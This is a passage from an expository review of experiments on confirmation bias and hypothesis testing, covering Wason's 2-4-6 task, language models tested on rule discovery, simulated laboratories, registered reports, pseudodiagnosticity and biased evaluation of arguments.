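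These results are good evidence that a simple prompt can improve the choice of tests. They also suggest why it works better than "try to prove yourself wrong". Someone who wants to refute "numbers rising by two" has nearly a million triples to choose from. If she has written "ascending", she only has to try a descending triple, and she can do that without doubting her guess or expecting a particular answer.

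However, the prompt suits this task particularly well because the crucial property has an obvious opposite, while the opposite of milk is less obvious. The people who listed properties also had to make triples that shared them, so they were in effect told to run positive tests. They might have done better if free to use their lists in other ways, although they did no worse than people given no advice.

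Presenting 2-4-6 as a triple that breaks the rule can also help. Branchini and colleagues describe an experiment by Sandrine Rossi and colleagues that did this, with "decreasing numbers" as the rule. People still based their guesses on the features of 2-4-6 and often tried rising triples such as 3-5-7. But these positive tests got a "no", because the guesses were entirely wrong instead of too narrow, as in the usual task. People heard "no" more than four times as often as those who did the usual task, and more than half found the rule at the first attempt.

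### Other people's hypotheses and other goals

In Cowley and Byrne's experiment, people testing the imaginary Peter's wrong guess tried to refute it far more often if they knew the true rule. They then knew that Peter was wrong and also had a specific alternative they could use to choose triples that would show it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages, but it does show that people don't try to refute other people's guesses indiscriminately. When Peter's guess was right, people who knew this never used negative tests to try to refute it, and people who didn't know did so in 6% of their tests.

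In Cowley and Byrne's second experiment, people rejected a wrong guess more often when it was labelled as Peter's than when it was labelled as their own. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because each group had only 16 people and the reported p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for a difference in the opposite direction, gives about 0.03.

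An opponent and an alternative hypothesis may help in different ways. Cowley-Cunningham reports five experiments with imaginary participants. In the first two, competing with an opponent made people more likely to try to falsify a hypothesis. In the other three, considering an alternative hypothesis helped people get from falsifying a guess to discovering the rule.

People will also test cases that their current guess excludes if they want something that they can find only there. Vallee-Tourangeau and New turned Wason's task into two stories about mixing three chemicals, and in both, people had to find out which mixtures were lethal. In one story, a mixture of 2, 4 and 6 units had killed a rat that carried plague, and the goal was to rid the city of rats. In the other, the same mixture had killed a parasite but also the elephant calf it was living in, and the goal was to save the calves.

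The hidden rule was "ascending numbers" in both stories. Of the 31 people trying to save elephants, 16 discovered it, compared with 8 of the 31 trying to kill rats. The elephant group tried 12.3 mixtures on average, of which 62% broke the rule, while the rat group tried 7.5, of which 33% broke it. Trying more mixtures may explain some of the difference in success. But changing only the story led people to try more negative cases, and *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* likewise concludes that people readily produce them when they serve a goal.

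Vallee-Tourangeau and New point out that people who wanted to kill rats had little reason to keep experimenting. A mixture of even numbers rising by two would work every time, and more experiments would only delay the extermination. Their theory of which mixtures were lethal was too narrow, but that did not stop them from killing rats. People who wanted to save elephants, however, needed to know which mixtures were lethal and which were safe.

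### The same task given to language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the task for language models. They tested five models in standard mode (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and three sizes of Qwen3) and six in a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers (Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and the same three Qwen3 models). Prompts based on the two-rule version and on thinking in opposites raised average success from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six models in reasoning mode. For the five in standard mode, the opposites prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%. Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10% with the two-rule prompt, and Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B also did worse.

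Models that tested more triples incompatible with their current guess tended to succeed more often. But switching Qwen3-32B from standard to reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Reasoning may have helped the models draw better conclusions from the answers they received.

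*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories of things instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule was "animals". Across 12 models, those that made a larger share of positive tests did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This is unsurprising, because the games encouraged overly narrow guesses, which only negative tests can expose. Success ranged from 12% for GPT-5-Nano to 75% for GPT-5.2-Chat, though developers have since released stronger models. The choice of tests wasn't the only source of failure. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, at least one of its guesses was about the words themselves, such as their first letter, rather than the things they named.

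## Simulated laboratories, unreliable data and working scientists

Wason's task has one simple rule, and the experimenter always answers correctly. Scientists look for laws with many parts, using results that may be wrong, so advice that helps people find the rule "ascending numbers" may not help in a laboratory. To find out, psychologists have made their tasks more like science and watched scientists at work.

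### Artificial worlds and the order of testing

In *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment*, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1977) had students watch particles move among shapes in an artificial world on a computer screen and form a hypothesis about the laws involved. The students then chose between pairs of further scenes to investigate. One scene in each pair would probably give observations that agreed with the hypothesis, while the other would let the student test an alternative. Students tended not to choose the scenes that tested alternatives, but when they saw a result that plainly contradicted their hypothesis, they rejected the hypothesis.

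In *Consequences of Confirmation and Disconfirmation in a Simulated Research Environment* (1978), the same team gave science students a more complex world and about ten hours each to explore it. Half first learned strong inference, Platt's routine of listing rival hypotheses and ruling them out one by one. Most students still looked for confirmation, and falsification was counterproductive for some.

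An early hypothesis about a complex world is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and someone who drops it at the first contrary result may lose the part that was right. Suppose the woman who blames milk drinks a lactose-free carton and feels fine. "Milk upsets my stomach" is false as it stands, but if she stops thinking about milk altogether, she won't reach the better hypothesis that lactose is to blame. This is the reasoning behind the proposal that people should look for confirmation while a hypothesis is new and try to falsify it once it is well developed.

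The evidence for this order is thin. Nobody assigned the students in the 1978 study to give up their hypotheses early or late, so those who did badly may have differed in other ways. When researchers imposed the order in simpler rule-discovery tasks, Tweney's participants were no more efficient, and Gorman's card players did worse than when they used disconfirmation throughout. Early hypotheses can also do harm. *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986) describes experiments in which people tried to identify a slightly blurred picture. They succeeded about 75% of the time if they saw it only in that state, but about 25% of the time if they had first watched it come slowly into focus from a much worse blur. Guesses based on the poor early data seem to have interfered with recognizing the picture.

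A task based on real biology gives the order some support. In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, Dunbar (1989) taught 20 undergraduates the basics of gene control and let them run simulated experiments on *E. coli*, a bacterium that makes certain enzymes only when the sugar lactose is present. They had to discover how three genes, I, P and O, controlled this. During training they had seen a gene that switched others on, so they all looked for another like it and expected the bacteria to make no enzyme without it. In fact, as Jacques Monod and François Jacob had discovered, I and O keep the enzyme genes switched off until lactose is present. Bacteria missing either gene made plenty of enzyme, even with no lactose.

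So every student soon had a falsifying result, but they differed in what they did next. Six reinterpreted the experiments to keep their hypothesis. Others kept looking for an experiment in which removing a gene would stop the enzyme. The rest tried to explain the surprising output, and only they discovered how the genes worked. The five students who found that the genes were inhibitors didn't run significantly more experiments than the others.

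In a second study, Dunbar let students reach their original goal, and the students then turned to the odd results and worked out the mechanism. An unfinished search for confirmation may therefore stop people from thinking of a rival hypothesis, even when they have all the evidence they need. Confirming first helped these students, but they could confirm their first idea only because it was partly right in the second version of the problem.

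### Results that may be wrong

The computers in these simulations reported every result correctly. Real instruments sometimes give wrong readings, so when a prediction fails, scientists can blame the instrument instead of the hypothesis. This is an example of the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that a hypothesis can only be tested together with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work.

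Suppose a woman playing Wason's game is 70% sure of her guess, and tries a triple that should get a "yes" if she is right and has an even chance of a "yes" if she is wrong. If the answers are reliable, a "no" refutes her guess. If 20% of answers are wrong at random, a "no" should lower her confidence only to 48%, and she should think it 59% likely that the "no" was a mistake. If she tries the same triple again and gets another "no", her confidence should fall to 22%. If she gets a "yes", it should return to 70%. So she can reasonably suspect an error, but not stay at 70% without checking. Checking takes a turn that she could have used to try a new triple.

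*How the possibility of error affects falsification* reports an experiment in which Gorman told groups of four that up to 20% of the feedback might be wrong, although all of it was right. About 60% of the time, groups protected their hypotheses by classifying contrary results as errors. About 40% of the time, they recognized that there was no error, but they had spent so long repeating experiments to check that they didn't test their hypotheses adequately. These problems may be why telling groups to disconfirm their hypotheses didn't help. The few groups that succeeded combined disconfirmation with replication.

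Some of Popper's followers assume that replication is enough to stop people from using error as an excuse. Gorman (1989), in *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference*, tested this with four experiments on versions of the 2-4-6 task. When people merely believed that some answers might be wrong, they proposed more triples, and in one experiment they also repeated the same triple more often. They could do this extra work when the number of turns was unlimited. In another experiment, Gorman made replication harder by limiting the number of turns and making each answer depend on earlier ones. People who thought there might be errors solved the problem less often than a control group, although there were no errors. In the last experiment, 20% of the answers were actually wrong for some participants. Those participants took longer and repeated more triples than the others, but found the rule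 less often.

These results may reflect a bias in favour of one's own hypothesis, but they could also arise because Wason's rule is so broad. Most triples people try fit it, so nearly all wrong answers will be a "no" that should have been a "yes", and a person who suspects every "no" will usually be right. Penner and Klahr (1996), in *When to trust the data*, separated the two explanations by adding narrow rules, such as "sequential even numbers between 2 and 100", for which people's guesses often get a correct "no". They gave 120 students either a broad or a narrow rule, about numbers or about animals. Half of the students were warned that up to 20% of the answers might be wrong, then received wrong answers on 20% of their trials and marked the answers they distrusted.

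With broad rules, 64% of the answers that students marked as errors had contradicted their hypotheses. With narrow rules, only 48% had, so these students were just as suspicious of answers that agreed with them. The breadth of the rule therefore seems to explain part of the apparent bias, although the share was 66% in a second experiment with 59 students and only the narrow number rule. In the first experiment, students who had been warned of errors also showed some reluctance to give up a hypothesis. They changed theirs after 60% of contrary answers, compared with 73% for the other students, but this difference didn't recur in the second experiment.

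Whatever their cause, errors made the rule much harder to find. In the first experiment, 48% of the students with reliable answers found the complete rule, compared with 17% of those with unreliable ones, who tried twice as many examples (22 on average, against 11). Half of the students who faced errors never repeated an example. Among those who did, 48% of repetitions were of trials with wrong answers, far more than the 20% expected by chance. Positive tests made up 76% of successful students' tests, compared with 88% of unsuccessful students'. Listing possible rules before starting didn't help in the second experiment, where only 7% of students who faced errors found the complete rule, with or without a list. None of the lists contained the right rule. Penner and Klahr suggest that people accept feedback by default while they are forming a hypothesis, and start to flag suspicious results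 as they become more confident in it.

### How scientists treat unexpected results

Scientists face the same choice between blaming the data and blaming the hypothesis. Kevin Dunbar, who devised the genetics simulation, also attended the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and recorded what the scientists said about their results. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 of these meetings, covering 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions.

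The scientists initially blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 unexpected results (88%). They offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results with further experiments, and the surprise recurred in 84. For these, the scientists gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones, so the share of explanations that involved a change in theory rose from 12% to 61%.

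The surprising result failed to recur in 70 of the 154 cases, so the scientists had good reason to be cautious at first. A laboratory that revised its theory after every odd result would often have done so because of effects it couldn't reproduce. The scientists also said in interviews that they knew how often methods go wrong. Their caution was roughly in line with the arithmetic above and with Popper's requirement of a reproducible effect before rejecting a theory.

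The scientists were less careful with results they liked. An expected result typically led straight to the next planned experiment, though a wrong incubation temperature can produce welcome results as well as unwelcome ones. Scientists who check only surprising results will correct the errors that count against their theories but keep some that support them. Control conditions, which these laboratories often included in their experiments, offer some protection because they can reveal a faulty method whatever the main result. The records can't show how many expected results were wrong, or whether the new theories were right.

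Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar pattern among 32 people who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. Each person read several descriptions of the pill. In some, it raised a brain chemical linked to happiness, and in others it stopped bacteria with no known link to mood from multiplying. After each description, they saw 40 patients' results one by one. At first, strong evidence for the pill had less effect on their ratings when the described mechanism was implausible, but by the fortieth patient this difference was no longer statistically significant. Starting out sceptical of an antibacterial drug for happiness is sensible, and Bayes's rule requires it, so people would be making a mistake only if no amount of evidence could change their minds.

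### Looking for the conditions under which a finding fails

When a prediction fails repeatedly, the hypothesis may be false, or it may hold only in some conditions. Greenwald and colleagues argue that researchers who test a theory, including those who follow Popper and try to falsify it, tend to miss the second possibility. When a prediction fails, they have to either give up the theory or keep believing it and revise the procedure. If they revise the procedure until the prediction succeeds and then report only the success, other people will think the finding is more general than it is.

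Their main example is the sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive with time. It entered psychology through *The Battle of Britain*, an American army film of the Second World War. Soldiers who saw the film thought better of the British on some questions after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation was that people forget the source's unreliability sooner than they forget the message. Textbooks repeated this for about two decades, until a 1971 review pointed out that nobody had satisfactorily shown opinions moving further towards the message with time. The later laboratory studies had shown only that the message's influence faded more slowly when the source was untrustworthy.

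Greenwald and a colleague then looked for the full effect in seven experiments and didn't find it. In 1978, another team found it and replicated it. That team had waited until people had read the message before telling them the source was unreliable, while most earlier researchers had told them beforehand. Greenwald's group confirmed that this timing was critical by repeating the successful procedure with the warning in each position. They found the effect only when the warning came after the message.

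In hindsight, Greenwald and colleagues think that both teams lost time by asking whether the effect existed, when they should have asked under what conditions it occurs. They admit that their own work might look biased towards falsification. Seven failed attempts were good evidence against the effect under the conditions they had tried, but little evidence about other conditions. They recommend "condition seeking", or taking a known finding and looking for its limits. The woman who blames milk could ask whether she also falls ill after yoghurt, a small glass of milk, or milk with a meal. She would expect some of these cases to break the pattern, but she would choose them to learn where it stops, not to overthrow her belief.

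Condition seeking resembles the search for a contrast that helped people on Wason's task. The evidence for it here is a single case, which some of the participants reconstructed after they knew the answer. They didn't compare the error rates of researchers who use the method with those of researchers who don't.

### Registered reports

Journals can also limit bias without asking researchers to change how they think. For a registered report, a journal's reviewers judge the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers may still hope for confirmation, but they can't hide a result that fails to support their hypothesis, and they can't easily change the hypothesis to fit the data.

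*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Newer studies found a smaller gap. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) matched papers from psychology, health and related fields, and compared 140 registered reports with 241 ordinary papers that stated hypotheses. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covered sport and exercise science but found only ten registered reports.

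| Count | What it measures | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Papers whose first hypothesis found support | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | Average share of a paper's hypotheses that found full support | 35% | 62% |
| Tsai and colleagues | All hypotheses that found support | 54% | 79% |

When Tsai and colleagues counted only first hypotheses, the figures were 70% and 86%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

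A figure of 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists tested. Even if all their hypotheses were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common standard, would support only 80% of them. But the figure doesn't show how many of the published claims are false, because practices with different error rates can produce it. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. They will get 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, which together support 42.5% of the hypotheses. If journals print only the positive results, readers will see a success rate of 100%, but only 6% of the published findings will be false. If researchers also try different analyses until something works, and this raises the chance of a false alarm to 30%, there will be 150 false positives.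 Readers will still see a success rate of 100%, but 27% of the published findings will be false.

Researchers can also write the hypothesis after they see the data. O'Mahony looked for signs of this in 12 ordinary papers and 12 registered reports, and found some in the ordinary papers but none in the registered reports.

The gap may also have innocent causes. Researchers choose the format, and they may prefer registered reports for testing ideas they doubt or repeating other people's findings. Worse research seems unlikely to explain why registered reports contain more failures. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers who rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers thought the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel. One of the study's leaders, quoted by the Center for Open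 Science in *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, called this evidence preliminary because the papers were not randomly assigned to a format.

Counting errors directly requires a field where the right answer is known. Parapsychology comes close, if one assumes that nobody has psychic powers. From 1976 to 1993, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* published an early form of registered report alongside ordinary papers. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that 8.4% of the 131 hypothesis tests in the registered reports were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% of the 232 in the ordinary papers. At the usual threshold, chance alone should make about 5% of tests significant. The rate in the registered reports is statistically compatible with that, but the rate in the ordinary papers is far higher. Wiseman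 and colleagues found no sign that the topic or date of the experiments explained the difference, but they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their methods.

Researchers can also preregister a study by publicly filing a plan before they begin, without any review of the plan or promise of publication. In *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026), 16% of the results from preregistered parapsychology studies were significant, compared with 46.6% from other studies. But *Preregistration in practice*, which compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, found no lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies.

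One reason may be that authors don't keep to their plans. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined sports science papers from 2024 and found that 61 of 134 preregistered papers (46%) reported full support for their hypothesis, compared with 608 of 1,072 others (57%). Of the 134 preregistered plans, 93 either contained no hypothesis or gave a different one from the published paper.

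## Experiments on how people search for and weigh evidence about their beliefs

The molecular biologists had colleagues, control conditions and repeat experiments to catch their mistakes. Someone who forms an opinion about a new neighbour or the death penalty usually has none of these, and may care far more about the answer than Wason's students cared about triples. Psychologists have often studied how people test such beliefs, but they have mostly measured whether people favour one side. This is easier to measure than whether people end up wrong, but a one-sided search can still lead to the right answer.

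### Questions for a stranger

In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) gave 58 women students a description of either a typical extravert or a typical introvert, and asked them to find out whether a stranger matched it. Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Raters had classified 11 of the 26 as questions for someone already known to be an extravert, such as what she would do to liven up a party. Another 10 were for a known introvert, such as what she disliked about loud parties, and 5 were neutral. Each group chose more of the questions for the type it was testing for than the other group did.

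Snyder and Swann tried to weaken this preference but couldn't. In a later study, they told some students that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and others that 23 were. The students understood what this implied about the stranger, but they chose much the same questions. Offering $25 for the most informative set of questions made no difference either.

In another study, 40 students each interviewed a stranger using the questions they had chosen. Twelve listeners then heard recordings of the answers without the questions. They rated the strangers whose interviewers were testing for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. The two groups of strangers were presumably much alike before the interviews, so the choice of questions seems to have misled the listeners. The interviewers, however, knew what they had asked. Almost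 anyone can think of a way to liven up a party, so such an answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an interviewer who realized this would hardly change her mind. Snyder and Swann didn't ask the interviewers what they had concluded, although they cite other work by Swann in which people who had tested hypotheses about someone regarded those hypotheses as confirmed.

The list also limited students' choices, because only five questions were neutral and every set of 12 had to include at least seven of the others. Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, therefore had 49 students write their own questions, five for each of two traits. The table shows the average number of questions to which a "yes" would indicate the trait or its opposite.

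| Trait the student was testing for | Questions about that trait | Questions about its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Submissiveness | 1.04 | 2.40 |
| Extraversion | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| Introversion | 0.83 | 2.25 |

Swann and Giuliano interpret their results as a preference for confirmation, because students asked about a trait more often when testing for it than when testing for its opposite. But students testing for submissiveness or introversion asked mostly about dominance or extraversion. Swann and Giuliano suggest that those questions may have seemed more informative or more comfortable to ask. The students' questions were fairer than those on the 1978 list. For example, "Would you be inclined to liven things up at a party?" is a positive test of extraversion, but it can produce a falsifying result because an introvert can answer no.

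In a second experiment, 68 students chose eight questions from a list of 20 to ask someone whom a personality test had labelled an extravert or an introvert. Half read that the test was wrong almost as often as it was right. On average, they chose 3.9 questions meant to find support for the label and 4.1 meant to find evidence against it. The others read that the test was extremely accurate. They chose 4.7 questions of the first kind and 3.3 of the second, which is still less than one question away from an even split. They also preferred questions worded as if the label were true, which make it harder for the person to contradict it.

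### Whether people prefer diagnostic questions

Critics replied that people choose diagnostic questions when they can recognize them. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes the main experiments. In 1982, Trope and Bassok disagreed with Snyder and Swann, and showed that people chose the more diagnostic questions when they could see how common each feature was in both groups. Skov and Sherman found the same in 1986, using two kinds of creature on an imaginary planet, Gloms and Fizos. Far more Fizos than Gloms wear hula hoops, but nearly the same share of each (32% and 28%) eat iron ore. If the two kinds are equally common, asking about hula hoops reduces the chance of misidentifying a creature from 50% to 30%, while asking about iron ore reduces it only to 48%. People almost always preferred a highly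 diagnostic question about a feature that counted against their hypothesis to a weakly diagnostic one about a feature that supported it.

Skov and Sherman gave their participants the percentages, but an interviewer has to estimate them, and her hypothesis may influence her estimates. In a third experiment, Swann and Giuliano found that just considering a belief led people to see evidence that seemed likely to support it as more diagnostic. Someone trying to ask the most diagnostic question may therefore choose a confirming one. Having a rival hypothesis seems to help. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Trope and Mackie in which people asked to write questions about a category wrote diagnostic ones only if they had a specific alternative to compare it with.

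Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992) found in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing* that people can also choose a good question and then misjudge the answer. For example, if the question is whether a creature wears a hula hoop, "yes" is stronger evidence that it's a Fizo than "no" is that it's a Glom.

### More evidence about one hypothesis

In 1982, Kern and Doherty gave 65 advanced medical students problems like this one. A patient has a rash and a fever, caused by one of two equally common diseases, A and B. The doctor knows that 84% of people with A get a rash, and she can look up one more figure: how often B causes a rash, how often A causes a fever, or how often B causes a fever. Doherty and colleagues argue that only the rate of rashes under B is useful, because it completes a likelihood ratio. If B also causes a rash in 84% of cases, the rash is no evidence either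 way, but if the figure is 21%, the rash favours A by 4 to 1. Only 11 of the 65 students chose the figure that completed the ratio in both of the problems they received. Psychologists call the usual mistake pseudodiagnosticity. People who make it often gather more data about one hypothesis and none about its rival.

Doherty and colleagues gave similar problems to 155 other students. In one, a friend lived in a brick house worth over $100,000, on either Street X or Street Y, and 81% of the houses on Street X were worth that much. Across three such problems, 69 students asked for another figure about the same hypothesis, 45 asked for the matching figure about its rival, and 41 asked for the remaining figure. Those who reached the right conclusion were on average 67% to 69% sure of it, whichever figure they had chosen. Only 11 of the 155 students were wrong, so poor choices caused few errors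 here. But the hidden figures happened to favour the right answer, and Doherty and colleagues point out that they could as easily have chosen misleading ones.

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choice often isn't a mistake. The doctor knows that her patient has both symptoms. If she thinks that each missing figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, she should expect it to be 50% on average, so disease A already has a probability of 0.84/(0.84 + 0.50), or 63%. Even finding that B always causes a rash would make B only 54% likely, whereas finding that A causes a fever in 10% of cases would make B 75% likely. According to Crupi and colleagues' formulas, looking up the supposedly worthless figure for fever under A should raise her chance of a correct diagnosis by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with one point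 for the recommended figure for rashes under B.

People's choices fit this analysis fairly well. Crupi and colleagues cite two experiments that Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan published in 1993. When the figure people already had was 65%, the best choice was to ask for another figure about the same hypothesis, and 59% did so. When it was 35%, it was better to ask about the rival hypothesis, and 57% did.

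This defence assumes that the missing figures are unrelated to the known one. But fever is common in many illnesses, and if a symptom that is common in one disease is usually common in the other, the doctor learns very little from the 84% until she knows the matching figure for B. Her search could therefore be sensible in the experiment but poor in a hospital. Crupi and colleagues conclude only that these experiments can't show that people search badly, not that people generally search well.

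Doherty and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which participants learned to look for the matching figure only if they found out that they had drawn a wrong conclusion and then saw a matching pair. Past research also suggests that people search more diagnostically when they have to choose between two actions than when they only want to know which hypothesis is true, according to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012).

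### Paying for useless evidence

In most of these experiments, people lose nothing by searching in a biased way. Jones and Sugden (2000), in *Positive confirmation bias in the acquisition of information*, made people pay for evidence in a version of Wason's selection task. The cards had various labels, but the problem was equivalent to seeing cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and testing the statement that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The statement covered only those four cards, so turning over the 2 couldn't help to prove or refute it. Each of 120 people played seven rounds. They paid one point for each card they turned over and received eight for correctly judging whether the statement was true. More points gave them a better chance of winning £10.

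Over the first six rounds, people bought the useless 2 about a third of the time. They bought the A in 74% of cases and the 7 in 43%, but made the best choice, buying just those two, in 29%. When the cards they turned over settled the question, they gave the right answer in 328 of 339 cases. Buying the 2 usually wasted a point without leading them to the wrong answer.

The letter on the back of the 2 could still influence people who bought that card. They judged the statement true in 74% of cases if they found a vowel, and in 43% if they found a consonant. Jones and Sugden calculate that someone who buys only the A, and accepts the statement unless the A refutes it, will be right 84% of the time. If she also buys the 2 and accepts the statement only when both cards fit it, she will pay twice as much and be right 74% of the time.

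Some of these people may have had a good reason to buy the 2. The four cards came from a pack of 100 in which vowels usually had even numbers on the back, and people could look through the pack for free before buying any cards. Someone who hadn't looked could learn something about the pack from the 2, and so make a better guess about the cards she left face down. Jones and Sugden suspect that some people made little use of the pack, because those who bought no cards judged the statement false 77% of the time, although it had a 64% chance of being true.

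Many people kept buying the 2 even as they gained experience. In the first round, 29 people bought the A and the 2, with or without the 7, and 18 of them still did so in the last round. After the sixth round, people learned which of their answers had been wrong, but this had no significant effect on what they bought next. Jones and Sugden suggest that the A usually led these people to the right answer, so they never found out that the 2 was useless.

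### Welcome and unwelcome arguments

People with strong opinions may also judge evidence differently depending on whether it agrees with them. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same two studies to people who believed that the death penalty deters murder and people who didn't. One study supported deterrence and the other opposed it, and each came with criticisms and replies. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Their beliefs also moved further apart after reading the studies, and this polarization made the experiment famous. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith regard the biased judgment of the studies as the more basic result and the polarization as a consequence of it.

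Lord, Ross and Lepper had used only one topic, and had supplied the criticisms themselves. Edwards and Smith therefore wrote short arguments on both sides of seven issues, including the death penalty, hitting children and parental consent for abortion. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and one for keeping it was that an executed person can't commit another crime. Edwards and Smith had recorded the opinions of 54 students several weeks earlier, and asked them to rate how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with it.

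Edwards and Smith found that on five of seven issues, students with strong opinions rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. There was no such difference on the other two issues, executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. The students also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. When they later wrote down their thoughts about some of the conclusions, they raised more objections to those they disagreed with. Edwards and Smith conclude that people tend to accept a welcome argument at face value but search their memories for ways to undermine an unwelcome one.

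Nobody knows the correct rating for these arguments, so the experiment measured one-sidedness. The two sides can't both have been right about the same argument, but the ratings don't show which side was mistaken, or whether both were. Edwards and Smith's first experiment also measured how students judged arguments, not whether the arguments changed their minds.

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) used a better measure of accuracy, which was whether reviewers noticed a misprint in a paper. The psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology to assess a paper about an invented experiment, and 67 replied. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for doing puzzles makes them less interested in them once the rewards stop, which behaviourists tended to deny. All the reviewers read the same introduction and method, but some read results that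 suited the behaviourist view and others read the opposite results, which Mahoney produced by swapping the labels on two curves. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 0 to 6 and the share of reviewers who noticed the misprint.

| Results in the paper | Quality of the method | Recommendation to publish | Noticed the misprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
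| None shown | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |

By mistake, the paper described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The error was the same whatever the results, but 71% of the reviewers who disliked the results found it, compared with 25% of those who liked them. The difference was statistically significant, even with only about a dozen reviewers in each group. Suspicion helped the reviewers who disliked the results find a real mistake, and the other reviewers should have been more suspicious.

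Mahoney also asked reviewers to predict how closely their ratings would agree with other reviewers' ratings. They predicted correlations of about 0.7, but the actual correlations were 0.30 for the recommendation to publish and 0.03 for the quality of the method.

### When distrusting surprising evidence is right

Edwards and Smith defend their participants by arguing that looking for a flaw takes effort and that an argument for an unlikely conclusion is more likely to contain one. The same reasoning helps to defend the molecular biologists, who usually blamed surprising results on their methods.

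To see how much this defence justifies, suppose a reader is 90% sure of her view about deterrence. She thinks that 80% of studies are sound and get the right answer, and that the other 20% are flawed and equally likely to support either side.

| | Study agrees with her | Study disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is flawed | 12% | 56% |
| Confidence in her view after reading it | 99% | 50% |
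| Chance of error if she doesn't check it | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of error if she checks it and finds any flaw | 1% | 6% |

A person who has time to check only one study should pick one that disagrees with her, as Edwards and Smith's participants seemed to do. Checking it greatly reduces her chance of error, while checking one that agrees with her doesn't reduce it, because she would keep her view even if she found a flaw.

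But the calculation also requires her confidence to fall from 90% to 50% as soon as she reads the unwelcome study, and to stay there unless she finds a flaw. If she stays at 90% because the study is probably flawed, she is ignoring the 44% chance that it is sound. The example doesn't justify polarization either. If she reads one study on each side and checks neither, they cancel out and she should return to 90%. An opponent who started 10% sure of her view should likewise return to 10%. Two people might reasonably move further apart if they disagree about which research methods work, but that disagreement has to exist before they see the results.

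Selective checking can also be reasonable for an individual reader but harmful when a journal's reviewers do it. Readers assume that reviewers have examined every paper with the same care. If behaviourist reviewers look for mistakes mainly in papers that challenge behaviourism, the journal will publish more of the mistakes that favour behaviourism, and readers won't know to allow for them.

The defence also assumes that people have good reasons for their initial beliefs. Edwards and Smith doubt that this is always true on subjects like abortion and gay rights. They found that some participants repeated the same objection in different words, which doesn't weaken the argument any further. Among equally knowledgeable participants, those with strong emotions about an issue did this more and showed a larger bias in their ratings and reading times. This suggests that people were partly defending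 their beliefs. However, people with strong feelings may have been surer of their views, in which case Bayes's rule would justify more suspicion of contrary arguments.

To measure how much of this suspicion is excessive, an experimenter would need to know how confident people were before and after reading a study, and how reliable they thought its method was before they saw the result. Mahoney came closest to measuring that perceived reliability, because some of his reviewers rated the method without seeing any results. They gave it 3.4, roughly halfway between the ratings from reviewers who liked the results and those who didn't.

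## Experiments on considering the opposite and on confidence

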